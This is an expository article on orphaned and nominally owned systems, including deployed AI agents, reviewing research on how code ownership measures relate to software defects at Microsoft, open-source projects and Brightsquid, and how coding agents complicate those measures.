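# Orphaned systems and how ownership structures affect the reliability of deployed AI

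## What it means to own a deployed system

An orphaned system is one that people still use although no current person or team has both the responsibility and the ability to change or stop it. Systems become orphaned through ordinary events, such as an engineer resigning, a reorganisation dissolving a team, or a project losing its budget. The software keeps running because it needs no day-to-day attention. Problems arise later, when it fails or when circumstances change and somebody has to decide what to do. AI systems can also be orphaned, including models that score loans or flag fraud, and agents, which are AI systems that act through tools and accounts as well as producing text or predictions.

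An owned system, by contrast, has a person or team that answers for it and that colleagues expect to maintain it, respond when it fails and decide when to retire it. Researchers have used "ownership" for all of these jobs and more. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 79 papers and found 28 different definitions. In that review, for example, the bug owner is the developer whose code caused the bug, while *Ownership in the Hands of Accountability at Brightsquid* (2023), a case study of a healthcare software company, uses bug ownership to refer to whoever is responsible for the fix, who may be someone else. *A Mosaic of Perspectives* (Suomi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2025) concludes that nobody yet has a complete model of how the kinds of ownership fit together.

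### Four senses of ownership

Owning a deployed system can mean having written it (ownership by contribution), being named in the records as responsible for it (declaration), getting the alert when it fails (operation), or having to answer for the outcome (accountability).

Contribution is the easiest to study, because version-control software logs who changed each file and when. But it is a poor guide to who looks after a system now, so Koana and colleagues separate authorship from responsibility for maintenance. It is also an unreliable record of authorship. *Code Ownership* (Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn, 2024) identified the developers of each file in 25 releases of seven open-source systems, once by counting commits (recorded changes) during the release and once by checking who last modified each line. In five of the systems, the two methods had no developer in common for the median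 file. The highest overlap was 40%. The overlap is low partly because 19% to 67% of files, depending on the system, did not change during a release. For these files, counting commits identifies nobody, while checking lines identifies people who may have stopped working on the system years ago. Contribution data may therefore not identify a current owner for old, stable software that nobody edits, which is where one would most like to know the owner.

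Companies record declared ownership in a register. Backstage, an open-source catalogue in which companies list their software, requires an owner for every component. Its *Descriptor Format of Catalog Entities* defines the owner as one party, usually a team, that ultimately answers for the component and has both the authority and the capability to work on it. But the field is mainly for display, and the same entry says automated processes should not use it to grant permissions, so naming a team there does not give it that authority or capability. *OPS02-BP01 Resources have identified owners*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends a similar register or owner tags on each resource. It also suggests group mailboxes as contacts so that notices still arrive after a person leaves, though someone still has to read them.

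The operational owner is whoever responds when something breaks. In larger companies this is often an on-call rotation, a group whose members take turns receiving the alerts and may not have written any of the system themselves. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook managed ownership of its software, and singles out individuals and on-call rotations as the two types of owner that matter most in engineering practice.

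Regulators care about ownership in the sense of accountability. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, describes a model owner as the individual accountable for a model's development, implementation and use, who also ensures that it performs as expected. The owner may also be the model's developer or user, though these are separate roles. In the US, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies are less specific. Their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for banks to identify the individuals responsible for key activities from development to monitoring. It does not define a single model owner, and it excludes generative and agentic AI.

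"Answering for" a system is ambiguous. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in distinguishing four kinds of responsibility: causing an event, having a role with duties concerning it, being legally liable for it, and being morally responsible for it. A person can easily have one kind without another. An engineer can cause a failure that it was somebody else's job to prevent, and *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, points out that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The role matters most for reliability, because its duties apply before anything goes wrong, when they can still change what happens.

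One system can have a different owner in each sense, and some companies now design for this. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives AI agents their own identities and attaches up to three roles to each. "Owners" handle configuration and credentials. "Sponsors" are accountable for the agent's purpose and decide whether the organisation still needs it. "Managers" can request access for an agent that reports to them but cannot modify or delete it. Only the sponsor is compulsory. A sponsor can disable an agent but cannot change its settings, so if the agent has no technical owner, the sponsor must find an administrator to fix it. Microsoft also allows a software account to be a technical owner, so one service can manage another without a person's involvement. According to Porter and colleagues, software can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, so a software owner can do the technical work but cannot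 be accountable for the agent.

None of the four senses is legal title, which has little bearing on whether anyone notices a fault. A company can hold the copyright to a program that none of its employees knows how to repair, and a volunteer can maintain a program whose copyright belongs to someone else. Koana and colleagues excluded papers on intellectual property from their review.

### Unowned, orphaned and nominally owned systems

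Facebook's vocabulary is useful because it allows for several owners at once. Ahlgren and colleagues use "asset" to mean anything that forms part of a system or that the company possesses, such as a source file, a database table or a configuration. They define its owner as "a set of people who take responsibility for the asset". The set may contain one person or a whole department, and it may vary by purpose. For example, the people who review changes to a file may differ from those who respond to an incident in it. An asset is unowned when the set is empty.

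One should therefore ask about ownership separately for each purpose, since a table might have three reviewers but nobody responsible for incidents. Ahlgren and colleagues note that companies usually have escalation procedures to ensure that every asset has an owner. They regard "ownership health", meaning whether the listed owner is the most suitable one, as the subtler problem. Facebook built a system to recommend better owners, but for some assets the best candidates may have left the company.

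A name in the register is therefore weak assurance. A nominal owner is someone whom the records list as owner but who lacks the knowledge, time or authority to act as one. Being unowned, being orphaned and having a nominal owner are three separate conditions, and they overlap in untidy ways:

- An unowned system need not be an orphan. An engineer whom no register mentions may look after it, accept responsibility for it and have all the access that the work requires.
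- An orphaned system need not be unowned, since the register may show the name of someone who left in the spring.
- A system with a nominal owner may or may not be an orphan. If the listed person can at least switch it off, it escapes the strict definition, though nobody may be able to repair it.

Debian, an operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of software packages, has long made a similar distinction. Its formal status "orphaned" is narrower than the sense above, because it means only that a package has no maintainer, and someone may still be able to change the package. In early December 2026, Debian's *Orphaned packages* listed the database library Berkeley DB 5.3 as orphaned for 1,124 days and a small tool called cvsps for 6,632 days, or more than 18 years.

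Debian has a separate procedure, called salvaging, for packages that have a listed maintainer but look neglected. The package must need work and a new upload, and show at least one sign of neglect, such as six months without visible activity. Volunteers give the maintainer the benefit of the doubt, so a package no longer qualifies if its maintainer replies to a bug report, even just to say that the fix will have to wait. This is probably the right rule for a community of volunteers, who would otherwise fight over packages. But a nominal owner can keep a package from qualifying for a long time just by answering e-mail.

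### The parts of a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system consists of several assets, each of which can have a different owner. Suppose a retailer runs an agent that handles refunds. A customer service analyst built it on a language model that the retailer rents from an AI company. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, gets a fraud score from a small model that the retailer's data team trained on past refunds, and then either pays up to $200 or passes the case to a person. After a year, the analyst moves to the retailer's logistics division, and the agent keeps running.

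| Part | In the refund agent | Likely owner after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The rented language model; the fraud-scoring model | The AI company; the data team |
| Training data and pipelines | Past refunds, and the code that feeds them into the fraud model | The data team |
| Prompts and configuration | The written instructions and the $200 limit | The analyst, on paper |
| Tools and permissions | Access to orders and payments, and the account the agent acts through | The IT department |
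| Monitoring | A dashboard and an error alert | Nobody; the alert still goes to the analyst |
| Business process | The refund policy and the customers it serves | The head of customer service |

The analyst still owns the refund agent by contribution, declaration, and operation, but has strong reasons to mute its alerts. The head of customer service is accountable for the agent. If only the analyst can edit the agent's instructions and the head of customer service can't stop it, then the person responsible for the agent has no control over it. The agent is then an orphan by the strict definition, even though everyone involved still works at the company.

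Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) describes ownerless agents as those whose creators have left the organisation. Software that looks for departures would miss the analyst's agent, because the analyst has only changed roles. When an administrator does assign a new owner, Microsoft gives that person full rights to edit and delete the agent, along with any files the previous owner uploaded, and removes the previous owner's access. This transfers authority in one step, but the new owner learns what the analyst knew about the agent only if someone wrote it down.

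The refund agent will face two kinds of problems, drift and incidents. Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that can make the model less accurate. If the retailer starts to sell furniture, the fraud model will receive claims unlike any in its training data. If fraudsters learn to imitate honest customers, claims that look the same as before will need a different score. The Federal Reserve tells banks to check whether a model still performs as expected after shifts like these in products, clients or market conditions. An incident is an event in which a deployed system fails or causes harm and someone must respond, such as the agent paying 400 customers twice in one night. Drift doesn't set off an alarm by itself, and it can cost money for months before anyone treats it as an incident.

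### Knowledge, attention and authority

The usual argument for having an owner, seldom spelled out, is that an owner supplies knowledge, attention and authority. Knowledge covers what the system should do and why someone built it that way, including why the refund limit is $200. Attention means that someone considers it their job to check the system. Authority is the permission, access and budget to change or stop it. All three affect reliability through maintenance (updating the system as its surroundings change), fault detection and repair.

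Porter and colleagues reach a similar view from ethics. They argue that a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the person's capabilities and support, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The logistics analyst's role fails the last two tests. *What's my role?* adds, from earlier work, that a role can fail because nobody assigns it, because two parties both hold it, or because nobody tells the holder. Double assignment is risky because each team can assume that the other is watching, and AWS lists overlapping ownership of critical infrastructure among the patterns to avoid.

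Experimental evidence on attention comes from a related activity, code review. Engineers at Meta often send a code change to a whole team for review rather than to a specific person. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that team members were leaving the work to one another. In a randomised trial covering code changes by about 12,500 engineers, their software picked one of its three top-ranked reviewers at random and assigned that person by name. Time in review fell by 11.6%, with no sign that reviewers rushed. The software ranked people partly on experience, so some of the gain may come from knowledge rather than attention. The trial supports the idea that a named person acts sooner on a task they are told about, but it leaves open whether that person would notice a problem such as model drift, which can occur without anyone being notified.

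The evidence on knowledge is correlational. Suomi and colleagues cite one study in which test suites belonging to engineers who had left the company were less effective, and another in which technical debt (the accumulated effect of shortcuts in code) grew faster where the owning team was not the main contributor. Both findings fit the chain, but they would also appear if engineers tend to leave products that are already in decline, or if the components that many teams must touch are the harder ones.

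A more basic objection is that a well-run organisation should not need any particular owner. Documentation can hold knowledge, automated monitoring can replace some attention, and a central team can have the authority to shut systems down. Suomi and colleagues argue that ownership ought to be transferable, so that even a person with a high degree of ownership can leave without undue strain. Where a company has managed that, losing an owner should have little effect on reliability, and the chain would predict little.

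Each of the three ingredients should also cause a different kind of failure when it is missing, so observation can in principle show which one is absent. If a newcomer with time and full access takes over the refund agent, they should notice faults quickly but take long to fix them. If the agent stays with the analyst, who knows it thoroughly but is busy elsewhere, faults should go unnoticed for longer, though the repair should be fast. A customer-service supervisor who understands the agent and watches it every day, but has no rights over it, should spot the double payments quickly and then lose time finding someone who can turn it off.

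## How code ownership is measured, and the first findings on defects

Researchers can seldom observe an owner's knowledge, attention or authority directly, but they have plenty of version-control history. Most studies that link ownership to faults therefore start from counts of who changed what. These counts measure ownership by contribution, so they share its weaknesses as a guide to who looks after a system now.

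### Ownership as a share of the changes

Two formulas are common. One counts commits. For a given developer and component, which may be a file, a library or a whole program:

$$\text{commit-based ownership} = \frac{\text{the developer's commits to the component}}{\text{all commits to the component}}$$

Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011), in *Don’t Touch My Code!*, applied this formula to Microsoft Windows. The other counts lines, and Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn credit it to Rahman and Devanbu (2011), in *Ownership, Experience and Defects*:

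$$\text{line-based ownership} = \frac{\text{lines the developer authored}}{\text{all lines in the component}}$$

In practice, the author of a line is whoever last modified it. A developer who writes most of a file in one commit therefore has a high share of its lines but a low share of its commits, while someone who makes dozens of small corrections has the reverse.

Bird and colleagues used the commit shares to calculate four numbers for each component: the ownership value, the total number of contributors, the number of minor contributors, and the number of major contributors. The ownership value is the highest share held by any one contributor. A minor contributor made less than 5% of the commits, and a major contributor made 5% or more.

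Suppose five developers have made 200 commits to a component, split 120, 60, 8, 6 and 6. Their shares are 0.60, 0.30, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. The component has an ownership value of 0.60, two major contributors and three minor ones.

If the developer with 120 commits resigns, the log doesn't change and the ownership value stays at 0.60. The value measures how concentrated past work was and doesn't reflect whether the developer is still there. Removing the developer's commits from the log makes the measure more misleading. The next developer made 60 of the remaining 80 commits, so the ownership value rises to 0.75, and the other three developers' shares rise to 0.10, 0.075 and 0.075. The component has lost the person who did most of the work, but by this measure it now has a stronger owner and no minor contributors. If the commits are kept instead, a new developer who takes over all the work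 counts as a minor contributor until their eleventh commit.

The refund agent is an extreme case of the same problem. If the analyst wrote every version of its instructions, the instructions have an ownership value of 1.0, the highest possible, and the value stays the same after the analyst moves to logistics.

The 5% threshold is a convention that suited large Windows components with many contributors. *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) uses a 50% threshold for single files, which have far fewer contributors. With that threshold, the example has one major contributor and four minor ones.

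### Minor contributors and failures in Windows

Bird and colleagues studied Windows Vista and Windows 7, which more than 2,000 developers built. They analysed binaries (compiled programs, shared libraries and drivers) because Microsoft could trace failures reliably to binaries but not to source files. They counted failures before release and in the first six months afterwards, but only those the development team thought important enough to fix. Microsoft's policies favoured strong ownership, so there may have been particular reasons why some binaries were weakly owned.

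For example, seventeen engineers made 918 commits to the library abocomp.dll during the development cycle. The most active engineer made 379 of them, or 41%. Five of the seventeen reached the 5% threshold.

The researchers expected binaries with many minor contributors to fail more often, because people who rarely touch a component know it less well and their scattered changes are hard to check and coordinate. They also expected fewer failures in binaries with a high ownership value, which suggests that one person has expertise and can answer others' questions.

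They first computed Spearman rank correlations, which equal 1 when two measures rank the binaries in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. The figures below come from the paper's table, which Bacchelli reproduces in the university lecture slides *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*. Churn is the amount of code that changed.

| Measure | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
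|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| All contributors | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Major contributors | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| Ownership value | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Churn | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Size | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The correlations with failures are very high for the number of minor contributors, but they are almost identical for the total number of contributors, so much of the pattern could reflect how many people were involved. The ownership value is more weakly related to failures, and the relationship is not statistically significant for Windows 7 after release. The correlations in that last column are all low, partly because many Windows 7 binaries had no reported failures yet at the time of the analysis.

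Size is an obvious confounder. Bacchelli's slides compare two anonymised binaries, one with 4 minor contributors and an ownership value of 49%, the other with 74 minor contributors and a value of 22%. The second had eight times as many failures before release and twice as many after. It was also larger and had far more churn, either of which could explain the difference.

Bird and colleagues therefore used linear regression. They began with a base model that contained one measure each of size, churn and complexity, then added the ownership measures and checked how much more of the variation in failures the model explained. They measured this with adjusted R², which penalises a model for extra variables.

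For failures before release, the base model explained 26% of the variation in Vista and 24% in Windows 7. Adding the number of minor contributors raised these figures to 46% and 70%. For failures after release, the gains were smaller, from 29% to 41% in Vista and from 18% to 21% in Windows 7. (The paper's text gives 28% for the Windows 7 base model after release, but only 18% fits the three-point gain in its table.) The researchers suggest that extra testing and stricter quality controls may catch some problems before customers see them.

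The regression also helps separate the effect of minor contributors from that of headcount. When the researchers added the total number of contributors instead of the number of minor contributors, the model explained 40% of the variation before release in Vista and 68% in Windows 7. The number of minor contributors explained significantly more in every case except Windows 7 after release, though the difference in Windows 7 before release was only two percentage points. So who the contributors are seems to matter as well as how many there are, and the evidence is stronger for Vista.

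Once the models included minor contributors, adding the number of major contributors and the ownership value improved them by only one to four points in total. The ownership value is the measure closest to the everyday idea of an owner, one person who does most of the work. The order in which the researchers added the variables made little difference. The results therefore support extra care with changes by minor contributors more strongly than they support having a dominant author. The direction of cause remains unclear, because engineers from elsewhere may come in to fix a binary that keeps failing before release.

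Bird and colleagues suspected that many people make small changes to components they barely know because of dependencies between components. A developer who has to fix media playback in Internet Explorer, for example, may need to edit the media library that the browser relies on, which someone else maintains. *Ownership in the Hands of Accountability at Brightsquid* reports that the data supported this explanation, since minor contributors to one component were often major contributors to another that shared a dependency with it. This suggests that many minor contributors were experienced engineers who knew one side of an interface much better than the other. Their minor contributions also provided much of the information about where faults would appear. When the researchers removed these contributions from an existing method of predicting defects, its performance dropped sharply.

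Minor contributors often have a good reason to make their changes, so banning them would block useful work. According to *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (2023), the paper recommends reviewing such changes more carefully and discussing them first with developers who have a higher share of the component. This is sensible, but it depends on those developers still being available, and in the example with 200 commits, the person to consult has resigned.

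The findings also come from one company with a particular way of working. In an earlier technical report, *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010), the same five researchers compared Vista with two open-source projects, the Eclipse programming environment and the Firefox browser. The relationship between ownership and failures was strongest in Vista, weaker in Eclipse and weakest in Firefox. They concluded that the more open-source a project's style of working is, the more team size matters for failures and the less ownership matters.

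### Measuring the organisation

Two members of that team had already studied Vista. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) examined where a binary's contributors sat in the company's reporting lines. Commit shares don't distinguish a change by a colleague who reports to the same manager from one by someone in another division, though the first is presumably easier to coordinate.

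They defined eight measures and illustrated them with an imaginary company of 100 people in three organisations. Its engineers have edited one binary 250 times. In the table, the "owning manager" is the manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits.

| Measure | Definition | Example | Expected to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of engineers | Current employees who have edited the binary | 32 | Lower |
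| Number of ex-engineers | People who edited it and had left by the release date | 0 | Lower |
| Edit frequency | Total edits | 250 | Lower |
| Depth of master ownership | How far down the hierarchy the owning manager sits | Level 2 | Deeper |
| Percentage of organisation contributing | The owning manager's staff as a share of their wider organisation | 7 of 30 | Lower |
| Organisational code ownership | Share of edits from the organisation that owns the binary | 200 of 250 | Higher |
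| Overall organisation ownership | Share of the binary's editors who report to the owning manager | 5 of 32 | Higher |
| Organisation intersection factor | Organisations that each made more than 10% of the edits | 2 | Lower |

The team collected these measures for 3,404 Vista binaries, which together contained more than 50 million lines of code. They used failures in the six months after release to classify each binary as failure-prone or not. Then they fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates a probability, to a random two-thirds of the binaries and tested its predictions on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. On average, 87% of the binaries the model flagged were failure-prone (its precision), and it flagged 84% of all the failure-prone binaries (its recall).

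For comparison, they built similar models from more traditional measures and computed accuracy across the whole set of binaries:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Code churn | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

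The organisational model had the highest precision and recall, and churn was second best overall. Test coverage, the proportion of the code that the tests run, was nearly as precise as the organisational model but missed almost half of the failure-prone binaries.

The organisational model's advantage over the churn model is less clear than it looks, though, because one of its eight measures, edit frequency, also appears in the churn model as the number of times engineers edited the binary. Nagappan and colleagues also compared separate models, so their figures don't show how much organisational structure adds to a model that already includes churn, size and complexity. Bird and colleagues ran that kind of test three years later for individual engineers' shares of ownership.

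Of the eight measures, the number of ex-engineers is the most relevant to orphaned systems because it is the only one that counts people who have left. A stepwise regression, which drops variables that add nothing useful, kept all eight, so the number of departures seems to have added some information. But the accuracy figures are for all eight measures together, so we can't determine from them how much of the result came from people leaving.

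The paper also reports that a binary that had shipped in an earlier version of Windows had, on average, 31 engineers working on it for Vista. Only two of them had checked in code for the same binary in the previous release, Windows Server 2003. Another 15 had worked on earlier versions of Windows, and the remaining 14 had no code in any earlier release. Very few of the people working on an old component had worked on it before, even though the product had thousands of engineers and plenty of formal owners.

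These measures only work in a fairly large organisation. Nagappan and colleagues estimated from a reduced analysis that about 30 engineers and three levels of management should be enough. One analyst built the retailer's refund agent, which is far too few people for these measures.

### One author or many

Rahman and Devanbu used version history to find the fragments of code that developers later repaired to fix a bug, then checked who had written them. This let them examine the faulty code itself rather than score whole files or binaries. The faulty fragments were more strongly associated with a single developer's work, although they should tend to have several authors if having more authors makes code worse.

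This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Windows results, because the two studies measured different things. A binary can have 78 contributors while each faulty passage in it is the work of one person. Similarly, Greiler and colleagues note that a binary with weak ownership can contain hundreds of files that each have a single owner. A high count of minor contributors means that many people changed a component, but not necessarily that several of them wrote the lines that failed.

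Rahman and Devanbu found that experience with the specific file mattered more than general experience. In *Ownership, Experience, and Defects*, a short review of the paper, Aranda (2011) explains that developers who knew the file introduced fewer defects, while their general experience in the project made no such difference. This brings the study closer to that of Bird and colleagues, because a minor contributor has, almost by definition, little experience with the component. Bird and colleagues describe Rahman and Devanbu's findings as similar to their own, with ownership measured differently.

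The practical advice still differs in one respect. Rahman and Devanbu would target quality checks at changes by single developers with limited experience of the file. Such a developer may well be the file's main author, for instance if they wrote most of it last month and nobody has worked on it since. An ownership value near 1.0 would make that file look safe, because commit shares can't show whether a sole author knows the code thoroughly or is merely the only person who has ever looked at it.

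### When an agent makes the commits

All of these measures count a commit as evidence that a person worked on the code and learned something about it. When a coding agent writes the code, a commit is weaker evidence of either, and the measures depend heavily on whose name goes into the commit log.

Take the component with 200 commits again, but suppose that an agent made the 120. Four people made the other 60, 8, 6 and 6, and each of them launched the agent for a quarter of its work. There are at least three ways to do the accounts:

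- The agent commits under its own account. The ownership value is 0.60, with two major and three minor contributors, and the top contributor is a non-human identity, meaning an account that software uses instead of a person.
- Each person commits the agent's work under their own name. They now have 90, 38, 36 and 36 commits, so the ownership value is 0.45, with four major contributors and no minor ones.
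- A researcher discards the agent's commits. The ownership value becomes 0.75, again with four major contributors and no minor ones.

A company could improve its ownership figures by changing a setting, because the three methods give different results for the same code and the same people. A model fitted to the Windows data would predict more failures under the first method, which gives three minor contributors, than under the other two, which give none.

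*Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) still uses a threshold like this, treating anyone who contributed at least 5% of a file's lines as one of its owners. If a company applied that rule to its logs without correcting for agents, an agent's account could qualify as an owner, and so could an engineer who had committed a few hundred generated lines after a quick glance.

Commit counts may also become a worse measure of how much work was done. Bird and colleagues could rely on them because earlier research had found a correlation above 0.9 between the number of changes a developer made and the number of lines they contributed, and the Windows data showed a similar correlation. An agent that commits after every small step, or one that commits a whole module at once, would not fit that pattern.

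It is harder to say whether agents would reproduce the minor-contributor effect. They plausibly would, because an engineer who uses an agent to change an unfamiliar component is in much the same position as the browser developer who edits the media library, and if agents make such changes easier, there will probably be more of them. But an agent can read the entire component before editing it, which a busy engineer from another team may not do, so it may understand the component despite having made few of the commits. Even an agent with a large share of the commits may know little about the component, since its hundredth commit benefits from the first 99 only if it has access to some record of them. Commit shares, whether small or large, will therefore most likely predict defects less well for agents than they did for Microsoft's engineers.

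The effect on people's understanding of the code may matter more. With human authors, a high ownership share at least identifies someone who once understood the component. If an agent wrote 60% of it and nobody read the result closely, there may be nobody who understands the component from its first day, even though nobody has resigned or changed teams. Line-based ownership, which Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn recommend for accountability, such as attributing authorship, would then identify the agent's account, which cannot be held accountable.

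A log could preserve more useful information by recording who requested and who approved each of the agent's commits. Approval is weak evidence of understanding, because people approve changes they have only skimmed, but it does identify someone to ask. Researchers could then test whether failures depend more on how many people have examined a component or on how many accounts have changed it. The two were hard to separate in the Windows data because engineers usually had to read the code before changing it.

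## Whether weak ownership causes defects

Code is weakly owned when many people have each made a small part of the changes and nobody has made most of them. Bird and colleagues found that weakly owned code in Windows failed more often. Other researchers have since repeated the study elsewhere to test whether the pattern is general and whether weak ownership causes the failures. The second question matters more in practice, because appointing an owner can reduce defects only if weak ownership causes them.

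### Open-source replications

Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (2014), hoped to confirm a general "ownership law" that projects should avoid minor contributors. They studied seven open-source Java systems, including the search library Lucene, using public datasets of faults found after release. Java has no close equivalent of a Windows binary, so they analyzed single files and packages, which are groups of related files. They counted changes both since the previous release and over the project's whole history.

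The researchers treated a correlation with faults above 0.5 as meaningful. For files, no ownership measure exceeded that threshold in any system. For packages, the number of minor contributors exceeded it in three of the seven systems with each of the two counting methods, but only one system did so with both. Package size correlated with faults at 0.40 to 0.90. When they held size constant, the correlation between minor contributors and faults never exceeded 0.47.

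In Equinox, a component of Eclipse, the top developer's share correlated with faults at −0.49 when measured over the whole history and at +0.60 when measured since the previous release. The packages and faults were the same, so the choice of period alone reversed the correlation.

The file-level results are weak evidence against an effect of ownership and deserve less weight than the package results, because the researchers kept the 5% threshold from the Windows study. At that threshold, someone who changes a file once can count as a minor contributor only if the file has had at least 20 changes, and few files change that often between releases. In two of the systems, the file-level correlation for minor contributors since the last release is exactly zero, probably because no file had any minor contributors.

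The data had problems too. Most of the projects used a version-control system that records who uploaded a change but not who wrote it, and the fault datasets missed any repair whose description didn't mention a bug number. Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015), in *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, therefore started again with seven different projects in six programming languages. These projects used Git, which records both the writer and the uploader. The researchers read the changes made after each release to identify bug fixes, and divided each project into modules by hand, from 16 in PHPUnit to 184 in Mono.

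The correlations appeared with better data. The table shows how strongly four measures of a module correlated with its number of bug fixes after release.

| Project | Lines of code | Number of developers | Top developer's share | Minor contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angular.js | 0.56 | 0.77 | −0.46 | 0.63 |
| Ansible | 0.77 | 0.79 | −0.25 | 0.80 |
| Jenkins | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.54 | 0.64 |
| jQuery | 0.79 | 0.85 | −0.52 | 0.71 |
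| Rails | 0.71 | 0.76 | −0.62 | 0.63 |
| PHPUnit | 0.80 | 0.42 | −0.02 | 0.79 |
| Mono | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.38 | 0.56 |

As expected, modules in which the top developer had a larger share tended to need fewer bug fixes in all seven projects, although the relationship was not statistically significant for Ansible and PHPUnit. Modules with more minor contributors tended to need more bug fixes in every project. But the number of minor contributors is almost the same measure as the total number of developers, because between 50% and 79% of developers were minor contributors to everything they worked on. The linear correlation between the two counts was 0.90 or higher in every project.

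The researchers then asked how much each measure helped explain the number of bug fixes. The first of several correlated measures added to a model gets most of the credit, so they averaged each measure's contribution over every possible order. They left out the measure of minor contributors as redundant. In each project the most important measure was lines of code, number of changes or number of developers, and the top developer's share contributed almost nothing in five of the seven. A manager who already knew those three numbers would learn little more about a module's bugs from its ownership shares.

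Foucault and colleagues suggested in 2014 that open source might differ from Windows because its projects depend on a few "heroes" who work on everything for years, while many others fix one thing and leave. The quality of the software would then depend mostly on the heroes. They called this a suspicion that still needed a proper study. In 2015 they counted minor contributors who were major contributors elsewhere in the project, as many were at Microsoft, separately from those who were minor everywhere. Neither count predicted bug fixes better than the existing measures.

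### Four Microsoft products

In 2015, Greiler and colleagues examined the same question again at Microsoft, using six releases of Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. They compared each file's ownership with the number of bug fixes that touched it. The correlation between the top contributor's share and bug fixes ranged from −0.25 in Windows to −0.48 in Office 365. When they averaged the shares over all the files in a directory, the correlation ranged from −0.46 to −0.68. It was negative in every release, so the pattern extends beyond Windows, at least within Microsoft.

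In a raw comparison, weakly owned files, in which nobody made more than half of the changes, had on average six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner. But a file needs at least three contributors to be weakly owned, unless two people split the changes evenly. In every release at least three quarters of the files had only one or two contributors, and some had changed only once. The sixfold gap therefore partly reflects the difference between files that several people kept changing and files that hardly anyone touched.

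Greiler and colleagues also trained a model that used only ownership measures to identify files with at least one bug. Its median precision was 0.74 and its median recall 0.38, so it missed more than 60% of the buggy files. For directories, precision was 0.76 and recall 0.60. The researchers accept that a lack of ownership can't explain all the defects.

### Counting reviewers as owners

A senior developer who reviews everyone else's changes but writes few of their own looks like a minor contributor in the commit log. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues therefore measured reviewing as well as writing in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (2016). They studied two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and four releases of OpenStack, a cloud-computing platform, and kept only modules in which every change had been reviewed.

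In their simpler formula, each change is worth one unit of credit, which its reviewers share equally:

$$\text{review ownership} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k} \frac{1}{R_k}$$

Here *C* is the number of changes to the module, the sum runs over the changes *k* that the developer reviewed, and *R<sub>k</sub>* is the number of people who reviewed change *k*. If a module has 100 changes and a developer reviewed 40 of them, each with one other reviewer, the developer's review ownership is 40 × ½ ÷ 100, or 20%.

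Between 67% and 86% of the people who contributed to a module had only reviewed changes to it. Depending on the release, 13% to 58% of the people who would count as minor contributors based on the commit log had a review share above 5%. Modules without defects after release tended to have more people who wrote little but reviewed a lot, while defective modules tended to have more people who did little of either.

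Thongtanunam and colleagues then controlled for a module's size, its churn and how widely changes were spread across its files. The proportion of people who wrote and reviewed little of its code was still significantly related to defects in five of the six releases. The top author's share was not significant in any of the three releases for which they could include it. This suggests that the lack of a dominant author matters less than the presence of people who don't know the module well. In Bird and colleagues' regressions, the number of minor contributors also explained much more than the top author's share did.

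The number of contributors is still a problem here. The researchers dropped it from their models because it was too closely correlated with the proportions, and they argued that a proportion already accounts for it. That is only partly true, because at most 19 people can each have made more than 5% of the changes. A module with 32 contributors must have at least 13 minor authors, however well the project is run.

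### Two replications from 2024

Earlier findings may conflict because researchers measured ownership differently. Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn found that the commit and line formulas shared only 0% to 40% of developers in the median file. They also tested both formulas against defects in the same 25 releases, using models that included 59 other measures of the code and its history. Commit-based ownership was the most important measure, and line-based ownership ranked sixth.

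This is probably the strongest result in favour of ownership, because the measure was compared with so many others. But a high rank means only that the model relied on the measure. The many files that nobody changed during a release have no commit-based owner, and they seldom had defects afterwards (the median across releases was 2%). The commit formula may therefore rank so high partly because it indicates whether anyone changed the file.

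The low defect rate in unchanged files also limits how far this research applies to orphaned systems. Most of these studies compare code that many people are changing with code that few people are changing, but an orphaned system may have nobody changing it. If orphaning makes software less reliable, it probably does so more by leaving existing faults unnoticed or unrepaired than by adding new ones. Repair time, which *U Owns the Code That Changes* examines, may therefore be a better measure of the effect than defect counts.

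Koana and colleagues repeated three of the earlier studies, including the one on Windows, on nine projects at the healthcare software company Brightsquid. At the file level, the top developer's share had an average correlation with bugs of −0.63, which fits the Microsoft results. But the number of minor contributors was only weakly correlated with bugs, at 0.17 on average, while the number of major contributors averaged 0.68, nearly the reverse of the Windows finding.

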